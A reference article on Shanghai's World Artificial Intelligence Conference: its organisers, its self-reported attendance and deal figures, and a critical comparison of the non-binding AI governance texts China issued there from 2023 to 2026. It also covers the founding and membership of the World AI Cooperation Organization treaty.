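# The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and China's AI governance announcements

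## Who runs the conference, what happens there and who attends

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC, 世界人工智能大会) is a yearly AI trade fair and policy forum in Shanghai, first held in 2018. Several Chinese ministries host it jointly with the Shanghai city government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies. Companies exhibit products, and researchers and officials give talks. Since 2024 the conference has also included the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, where delegations from governments and international organisations discuss how to manage AI across borders. The ninth edition ran from 17 to 20 July 2026, and China's president, Xi Jinping, attended for the first time.

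### Origins in industrial policy

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces WAIC directly to the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan), issued in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet. In the plan, the cabinet called AI a new focus of international competition, undertook to build an early lead, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

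Shanghai's government followed within months with "implementation opinions", the Chinese administrative term for a local plan that carries out a national one. The plan set out 21 measures, according to China Daily's *Shanghai positions itself as nation's AI hub* (2017), and aimed for a local AI industry worth more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) by 2020, with ten "benchmark" companies and six areas for demonstrating applications. The conference opened the next year. The city's action plan for 2019–2021, quoted by Thome, listed WAIC among the "hub-type innovation platforms" that were to gather innovation resources from around the world.

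In September 2022 Shanghai's legislature wrote the conference into law. Article 11 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) names WAIC and the China International Import Expo as channels for bringing foreign academic conferences and joint research institutions to the city. Article 31 allows the city to spend its special funds on important international exchanges in AI. The regulations were China's first provincial-level rules for the AI sector, as Xinhua reported in *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022). Most of the provisions promote the industry, covering computing power, data, land, loans and talent.

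Shanghai has a large AI industry, which city officials credit for the conference's growth. The city's 394 AI companies with at least 20 million yuan in yearly revenue reached a combined 637 billion yuan in 2025, up 39.5% in a year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026).

### Hosts and operator

The central ministries bring authority and policy announcements. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, presented the 2026 conference to the press in June, as Xinhua reported in *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). At the event, it and other departments jointly released an action plan on international AI cooperation. The industry ministry handles the commercial side. Its vice-minister, Ke Jixin, told the main forum that robots must get better at meeting factories'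 needs, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, took questions at the last press conference before the opening, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The two scientific bodies presumably lend the event academic standing, but their role is harder to see. Within the city government, the Commission of Economy and Informatization oversees the AI sector under the 2022 regulations.

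Donghao Lansheng, a state-controlled exhibition firm listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, does the practical work of running the conference. It also runs the Shanghai Marathon and a large pet fair. Donghao Lansheng's *关于对外投资设立两家全资子公司的公告* (2024) records its decision in July 2024 to put 50 million yuan into a subsidiary for WAIC alone. The firm earns its exhibition income by selling booths, tickets, advertising and sponsorship, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). Organising exhibitions of all kinds brought in 842 million yuan in 2025, just over half its revenue. Management wants to turn the four-day conference into a year-round business, which it calls "4+365", and has taken the brand to Singapore and Hong Kong.

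This arrangement matters for every number below. The organisers count the visitors and the deals themselves, and they also sell the booths.

### What happens at an edition

Xi gave the keynote at the opening ceremony of the 2026 conference on 17 July. About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the High-Level Meeting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The figure for the whole conference was 102 countries and organisations combined. The host summarises such a gathering in a Chair's Statement, which participants do not sign. The 2026 text, which Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), uses two terms that are common in Chinese documents on AI governance: the "Global South", meaning the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin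 America, and "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Most of the programme consists of forums. The organisers promised more than 140 and counted 158 at the end, on topics from quantum computing to AI and the electricity supply. In 2026 they added a research conference, WAIC Academic, led by Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It accepted 57 of 282 papers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).

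Most visitors come for the exhibition. In 2026, 1,117 companies exhibited across 100,000 square metres, showing 108 chips and more than 300 robots. Elsewhere in the city there were robot fights, robot-dog races and a walking route past AI sites. Start-ups have their own zone, WAIC Future Tech, where nearly 180 projects chosen from more than 1,200 applicants pitched to investors. The organisers also give the SAIL Award, which they call the conference's highest honour, for technical breakthroughs and practical use. They announce a list of 30 projects some weeks ahead and present the awards during the conference.

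A programme called WAIC Connect brings in delegations from companies that want to buy AI products (177 of them in 2026) and matches them with exhibitors. Organisers add up the purchases that buyers say they intend to make, which came to 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion, in 2026. This total does not show how much the buyers later paid for. A separate list covers investment projects in Shanghai that partners sign at the closing ceremony.

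Exhibitors use the fair to show new products, as several did in 2026. Huawei brought its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links large numbers of AI processors to work as one computer. US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced technology out of China, as Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* notes, so a domestic machine of this class has political as well as commercial value. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, gave the first public showing of a server built around its own processor. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, the eve of the opening, and presented it at the conference as the world's biggest open model (one that anyone can download and run), according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). StepFun, a Shanghai developer, showed a phone with an operating system it had designed for AI agents, programs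 that carry out tasks by themselves.

Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* describes robots on the exhibition floor dancing awkwardly or taking six minutes to make a cup of tea, and reports that few applications outside office software really worked. Some founders told the outlet that they were quickly using up years of savings. The conference still drew crowds, and tickets reportedly resold for more than 1,000 yuan.

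The organisers' figures below compare the last two editions. The 2025 figures come from Donghao Lansheng's annual report, except the number of prize-winners, which comes from China Daily (2025). The 2026 figures come from the city government and China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibition area (square metres) | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Visits | 355,000 | over 400,000 |
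| Invited experts and leading figures | 1,572 | 1,568 |
| Holders of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal | 12 | 11 |
| Intended purchases (yuan) | 16 billion | 20.36 billion |
| Investment in signed projects (yuan) | over 45 billion | over 40.9 billion |

The fair's floor space grew by almost half, while the number of guests stayed flat. Investment in signed projects seems to have fallen, although the two totals may not cover the same kinds of deal. The attendance figures in the annual report count entries, so a person who came on three days is counted three times. The organisers' numbers also do not always agree. Donghao Lansheng says the 1,572 guests in 2025 came from 91 countries and regions, while China Daily reported 73 on the opening day.

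### From 2018 to 2026

The first edition took place in September 2018. Wu Qing, then Shanghai's deputy mayor, stressed that the State Council and the industry ministry supported it. Xi sent a letter of congratulation in which he called AI an opportunity for development that also raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, on which countries should work together. Six years later, the organisers built a meeting around this diplomatic theme.

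The conference became known abroad through a conversation on 29 August 2019 between Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Ma argued that computers can never surpass human intelligence because humans made them. According to CGTN (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, he added that he had seen humans make computers but never the reverse. He expected AI to help people know themselves better and saw no threat in it. Musk replied that these were "famous last words", according to PTI's *Jack Ma takes on Elon Musk over future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He disagreed about how clever machines could become and worried about people losing control to them. Neither man offered much evidence, and the conversation moved on to Mars, jobs and education. They agreed that the world's population would collapse within decades, which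 Musk thought would be the biggest problem of the next 20 years if AI turned out benevolent.

The pandemic pushed the 2020 edition mostly online, with livestreams and a virtual exhibition hall. During that edition, the city founded the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The next two years combined physical and online events, and visitors to the fifth edition, in September 2022, could watch a robot do calligraphy. The organisers have promoted the size of the online audience ever since 2020. Thome gives their figures as 253 million viewers in 2020 and more than 2 billion in 2024. For 2026 they announced over 3 billion views, and the earlier figures can hardly refer to separate people either.

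The July 2023 conference was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the attention went to large language models, the technology behind such chatbots. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization, a partner since 2018, launched an alliance on AI in manufacturing there. In 2024 the organisers added the High-Level Meeting, where China issued the first of its declarations, and the fair drew about 300,000 people. At the 2025 opening, the premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation. In July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the organisation. By then Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, could call the conference China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector".

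### Who comes from abroad

In the early years the foreign guests were mainly business people. *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019) reports that executives from nearly 300 companies attended in 2019, including the American firms Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The United States and China were in a trade conflict at the time, and BNN Bloomberg interpreted Elon Musk's presence at a government-backed conference as a signal to Washington. Musk appeared by video link in later years. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, also spoke in that period.

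By 2024 the exhibitors were mostly Chinese, with Tesla and Qualcomm among the exceptions. Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon took part in 2025, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Schmidt said that on a visit in 2023 he felt China had not yet grasped the potential of AI, and he praised the "tremendous progress" its models had made since.

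The prominent foreigners at the 2026 conference were politicians: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

Thome argues that US representation has declined as the conference has become more international, and notes that none of the famous Western guests the article lists from earlier years came in 2026. But Kissinger had died in 2023, and Hinton is a British-Canadian who works in Toronto, so their absence is poor evidence of an American retreat.

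The organisers can point to 432 foreign speakers and 11 laureates, but the first number does not separate Americans from other foreigners. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who works in Canada, gave a keynote on machines that learn from their own experience. *WAIC Highlights Part Two* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also names Bengio and Gilles Brassard, both of Montreal, and Omar Yaghi, a Berkeley chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 2025. John Hopcroft of Cornell, another Turing laureate, called for changes in university education, as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee reported in *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). These five and Yao account for six of the eleven laureates. Two of the six teach at American universities, and WAIC Academic drew other researchers from the United States.

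American scholars still come, so Thome's claim looks wrong for academics. It looks right for executives and people with a government background. The committee's account of the opening day names only one company head, Yin Qi, the chairman of StepFun, and the Chair's Statement lists no American among the dignitaries. Determining whether the American share of all speakers has fallen would require a list of speakers by nationality for each year.

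## The governance texts China has issued at the conference

None of the governance texts that China has issued at WAIC is binding, and the published versions carry no foreign government's signature. The agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 is a separate treaty. The texts are mainly useful as evidence of what Chinese officials want from other countries and from AI companies. Their wording on safety has shifted from year to year, and not always towards stricter demands.

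### Forerunners

Shanghai's first text of this kind was the "Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai". A committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies issued it at the committee's founding meeting on 2 July 2019, almost two months before that year's WAIC. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists eight objectives: facing the future, putting people first, clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation. The initiative was only loosely connected to the conference, where the committee promised to announce the results of a worldwide call for papers and case studies on AI security. The city commission described the initiative as Shanghai's declaration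 "to the whole country and the world".

The later texts derive from a national document, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi Jinping announced it in October 2023 at the Beijing forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Much of it is about equality between states. The *Initiative* calls for every country, whatever its size or political system, to be equally free to build and apply AI, and for anyone supplying AI abroad to obey local law. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep countries from building or applying the technology. That description fits American export controls, though the text does not name the United States.

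On safety, China proposed a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. These were all suggestions to other countries.

### The Shanghai Declaration, 2024

Officials released the Shanghai Declaration at WAIC on 4 July 2024. It was meant to extend and implement the 2023 Initiative, according to *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024).

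The Declaration is not a joint communiqué, although it is full of phrases such as "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide to jointly combat". The full text in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has no list of signatories. Its last paragraph looks forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists and industry, so governments had probably not already agreed to it.

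Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the Declaration at the opening ceremony, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and hosts a forum at WAIC. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) names the city as the issuer. The "we" is therefore best understood as the Chinese hosts, writing as if the meeting had reached agreement.

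The first and longest of the five parts covers development: research, data, skilled workers and industrial uses. The second covers safety. The third, on global governance, supports the UN as the "main channel" and calls for developing countries to have more say. The last two parts, both short, cover public participation and uses of AI in areas such as health care and elderly care.

The Shanghai Declaration leaves most of the work on risk to individual governments. It encourages each of them, "in light of their national conditions", to write laws and set up the risk-based testing system already proposed in 2023, along with ethical review of research. For industry, it encourages "self-discipline norms" and accountability rules, which it does not define. It omits the demand that AI always remain under human control. The closest passage calls for using AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of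 human decision-making and supervision".

### The Action Plan, 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference on 26 July with three proposals: wider access to existing AI, joint research and joint governance. In the official summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published in English, Li said that humans should control AI however the technology develops. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the main messages were very similar to those of Li's 2024 speech, although the full remarks, which the government did not publish, went into more depth.

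The 13-point Action Plan came out the same day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists the conference itself as the publisher. Liu's China Daily opinion piece, *A new paradigm* (2025), described the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the plan's text names no partners. Concordia AI was more sceptical, considering the plan's practical effect uncertain because the central government had not issued it directly and nobody had publicly named a government body to carry it out.

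Of the texts issued at WAIC, this one has the most to offer on risk testing. Under point 10, countries should assess risks promptly, "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The drafters also want more money for research that makes AI systems easier to interpret. Other points add to this:

- Point 5 covers technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, the groups of developers who share their software freely.
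- Under point 9, public bodies should regularly check the safety of the AI they use in services such as health care and transport.
- In point 12, the drafters encourage leading AI countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. They place this under capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI industry.

The last of these is the most practical idea in the plan, since a country without its own testing laboratories could then rely on assessments made elsewhere. But the plan is weaker on human control than the premier's speech that morning, because it contains only the word "controllability", with no indication of who should be in control.

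The White House had published its own AI action plan that week. Geopolitechs found that both plans supported innovation, infrastructure and openness. The American plan relied on US leadership in setting standards, while the Chinese plan again favored the UN.

### The Chair's Statement, 2026

China issued the 2026 Chair's Statement on Friday, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Friday was the first of the conference's four days, and most of the forums had yet to take place. This makes it hard to accept in full an account, reposted by the brokerage platform Webull, that China wrote the statement "on the basis of extensive consultation" and that it reflects international consensus. At best the statement summarises talks among the delegations, and the hosts must have drafted much of it beforehand.

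Points 7 to 9 of the 15 contain most of the material on safety. Point 7 returns to the language of 2023, with the aim of ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". It also proposes laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, the same four measures that Xi listed in the keynote.

Point 8, which is new, begins with the danger that frontier AI poses to computer systems and to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It then directly addresses "global leading AI enterprises", which should conduct research with prudence, give large language models "necessary guardrails", deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, mentions in its introduction "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" between the United States and China aimed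 at frontier models, which probably helps explain why the subject appeared that year. Many of the leading companies are American, so China was partly addressing firms over which it has little authority.

Under Point 9, AI agents need "clearly defined decision-making authority", limits on what they may do, a record that lets others trace their actions, and a way to raise alerts. Three Chinese agencies had already issued domestic guidelines on agents, which they defined as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported in May.

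In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, the Shanghai-based Fudan University researcher Yao (2026) takes these points as a sign that AI governance is moving from principles to more concrete matters. The subjects are indeed more concrete, but the means of addressing them are no more so than before. The statement does not define a "leading" company, set a threshold for dangerous capabilities or propose any way to check compliance. It also omits the explicit call for risk testing found in all three earlier texts.

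| | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Declaration | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | A system based on risk levels | The same, according to national conditions | A testing system, with mutual recognition of assessments | No explicit call |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision" | "Controllability" | AI "always remains under human control" |
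| AI companies | Developers should make AI explainable and predictable | "Self-discipline norms" | Dialogue between companies on ethics and safety | Prudent research, guardrails and safe deployment by leading companies |
| Cyber threats | Theft of personal data | Hacking and malware | Data security | Threats to critical infrastructure |
| AI agents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Limits on authority, tracing and alerts |

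The omission of testing may be accidental, since "tiered and category-based management" in point 7 presumably requires some assessment of risk. But it still makes the 2026 text less useful than its predecessor for building a shared system of safety tests.

The statement also differs on open source. The 2025 text called for building open-source communities across borders and sharing resources openly. The 2026 statement still describes open source as "vital", but calls for countries to encourage it "in a responsible manner" and to "respect the independent choices of enterprises". This wording leaves room for a company to keep its best model closed.

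### Xi's speech and the dispute over it

Xi's keynote on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), carries more authority than any of the conference's own texts. In the text published in Chinese and English, Xi offered four "observations", on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. He also announced help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places.

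Under the first heading, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that this was notable because of speculation that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their models openly. Frontier models are expensive to train, so developers need the revenue from closed models, and a powerful model becomes more dangerous once anyone can download it. Schaefer still sees a strategic reason to continue, because cheap open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

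The second heading combined caution about AI with a complaint about foreign policy. Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI and to keep it "always under human control". He then opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) treats this as a longstanding Chinese objection and links it to US-led restrictions on technology. Xi gave no test for telling an overstretched security measure from a justified one, so withholding chips or models for fear of misuse could count as either.

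Near the end of the speech, Xi said that, with AI advancing so fast, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". AI researchers use "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, interprets Xi's sentence as a warning that this could happen.

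Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, is more careful in the DigiChina forum. Arcesati notes that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI; Xi's warning at a Politburo session in January was about future technologies in general. But Chinese officials have long used "controllability" to mean several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, also seemed to widen human control to include preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati therefore doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment in safety researchers' sense of the word, which is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Arcesati sees the word "inherent" as the best evidence for such a concern,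 because it could refer to flaws in the models themselves.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. Xi gave it a prominent place, and had discussed it at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu argues that Chinese decision-makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, in Lu's view, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns.

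Lu describes how much attention Xi gave to safety, while Arcesati asks what Xi meant by it, so the two analysts disagree less than it first appears. The earlier texts partly support Lu, since Li put governance last of three proposals in 2025, while Xi put security second of four. But the shift is only partly new, because Xi had already called for human control in his 2023 Initiative. The Chinese word Xi used for loss of control, 失控, can describe anything that gets out of hand. He tied it to the speed of AI development, so he was clearly referring to the technology, but one clause is not enough to tell whether he meant a model that resists correction or a technology spreading faster than officials can regulate it.

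Later policy would be better evidence. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati suggests watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the state merely increases its control over the industry. Lu also leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on developers of general-purpose models.

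### The initiatives released alongside the speech

Government departments also issued their own texts on 17 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other organisations proposed an initiative on "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability" for AI agents. It aims to let agents from different companies and countries work together, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). This requires common ways to identify agents, shared technical interfaces, communication rules, and infrastructure that does not tie users to one company. The regulator also wants safeguards at each stage, from design to operation, and clearer rules for moving data across borders. The initiative invites governments, companies and researchers to develop these standards but creates no obligations.

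Identification has political consequences because a system that lets a user verify a foreign agent could also let a government monitor it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended several of the smaller forums, told DigiChina that speakers there discussed whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, led work on the second text, the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas: data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, industrial uses, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and ethics. Safety is one part of a plan that is mostly about spreading the technology. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global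 South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", meaning WAICO's, although the ministry did not name the organisation.

A third text, on AI ethics, appeared under the guidance of the industry ministry, which promised to work with international organisations to implement it, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). This partly answers Concordia AI's objection to the 2025 plan, because each of the three new documents has a government department behind it that outsiders can ask about progress.

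### Sovereignty and individual rights

The main criticism of these texts is that they protect governments better than people. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, a Jamestown Foundation article, that China promotes a model built on sovereignty, state control and cooperation between states. The 2025 Action Plan, for example, includes privacy and data security but omits freedom of expression and access to information. Wang fears that repeating such language in many forums will make it seem normal for state law to override human rights standards in digital services.

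Wang also claims that the texts contain little about anyone outside government, which is only partly right. The Shanghai Declaration includes public consultation and a role for "social organizations, and individuals", and the last point of the Action Plan is about including companies and researchers. But on free expression, the criticism holds for the Declaration too, and for the Chair's Statement, which came out four months after Wang's article. The 2026 statement mentions workers' "rights and dignity" and personal information, but not the right to speak or to seek information.

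This omission has practical consequences because Chinese AI models spread abroad along with the diplomacy. China's rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to block content that endangers national security or damages the national image. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. In 2023 the Initiative asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. Wang also notes that the following year China refused to back a blueprint on the subject that dozens of countries supported at a summit in Seoul. At the next such summit, in early 2026, the United States stayed out of the joint declaration as well.

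China's case for sovereignty starts from the unequal distribution of AI. Yao argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and skilled people, and that the rest risk having to live under rules that others wrote. Developing countries therefore need to be able to choose, apply and govern AI on their own terms. In this view, effective global governance looks for common ground between political systems without requiring every country to copy one model. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the offer probably carries more weight in countries without frontier AI companies, a group that includes most of the world.

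Yao's argument is a reasonable response to domination by foreign governments and companies. But Wang is concerned with what a government may do to its own citizens, and giving every state an equal vote would not change that. Costigan also doubts that China would apply its principle of cultural diversity when its own political interests were at stake. Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on local government data, indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

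## The World AI Cooperation Organization and other international efforts

WAICO is based on a treaty and can bind governments, unlike the conference's declarations. China went from a proposal to a signing ceremony in less than a year and ratified the agreement less than four months later. In November 2026, Chinese officials were still working to get the organisation running.

### From proposal to treaty

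Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in his opening speech on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Officials said they were considering Shanghai for the headquarters, but gave few other details. The ideas behind the proposal predate the speech. At the 2025 High-Level Meeting, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, described Xi's 2023 Initiative as the "blueprint" for global AI governance. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, traces WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) to two of the Initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a public good that the UN should help to spread.

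Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. He suggested that the new body could set rules and help make AI a public good. US President Donald Trump had already left the country. By 17 June 2026, China was "stepping up preparations" and inviting everyone to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). That day, CGTN presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide".

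Any negotiations in those months took place out of public view. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) notes that before the signing, no country had publicly announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

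Eight more countries followed two weeks later. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the rest were represented by their diplomats in China.

On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Guo did not name the country that had joined since July or mention any other ratification.

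A government that signs such a treaty declares that it intends to join, and should not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It is bound only once it has ratified the treaty, which often requires a vote in parliament, and enough others have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. After that the organisation still needs staff, money and a head. The ministry calls countries "founding members" as soon as they sign, so the figure of 38 is little guide to how many have accepted obligations.

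*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (roughly, "Global AI governance depends on action"; 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, praises the speed of China's ratification and argues that technology is advancing quickly while governance remains fragmented and developing countries have too little say in it. China's speed is a poor guide to what other countries will do, because China proposed the organisation and will host it, and its legislature hardly ever resists a treaty that the leadership has signed.

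Other governments can take much longer to ratify an agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU signed on the first day and ratified it 20 months later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Georgia also signed that day and has since signed the WAICO agreement, but the database records no Georgian ratification of the convention.

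### Who has joined

The first 37 signatories are below, by region. SESEC counts Russia as Asian, but it appears here under Europe.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
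| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

According to SESEC, a Chinese government-linked centre for scientific exchange estimates that these countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate seems slightly high, and China alone accounts for about two-fifths of their combined population.

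No EU member is on the list, and neither are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. China is the only one of the 37 countries with companies close to the AI frontier, and any rules the members agree on would leave out every leading American developer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* therefore overstates the signing, for now, in calling it a significant step toward coordinated global AI governance.

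India's absence also shows the limits of China's appeal among developing countries. BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, is usually counted as having ten full members. Seven of them signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not. In South-East Asia, seven of the eleven states signed. Thailand did not, even though its prime minister spoke at the conference the next day.

### What the agreement provides

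WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN, although the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement contains the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which Chinese diplomats have long used for the Belt and Road. SESEC reports that the principles also include respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and that any state may join.

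The organisation's main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Observer status lets a cautious government follow the work without joining. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

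SESEC's summary does not cover how the Council votes, how members share the costs or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. Voting and funding will largely determine how much control China has. If each country has one vote, the other members could outvote China. But China will have influence under any voting rule if it pays most of the costs.

WAICO's three work priorities are to help developing countries build AI capacity, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI and development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, describes more technical functions, namely harmonising standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. Reducing risk is among WAICO's general aims, but none of the three priorities covers testing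 models or preparing for accidents.

### The capacity-building offer

Capacity-building has been the main theme of China's AI diplomacy at the UN since July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the subject. The non-binding resolution calls on richer countries to help poorer ones with training, technology and infrastructure. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that also suits China's case against American export controls. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, including the United States. China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier.

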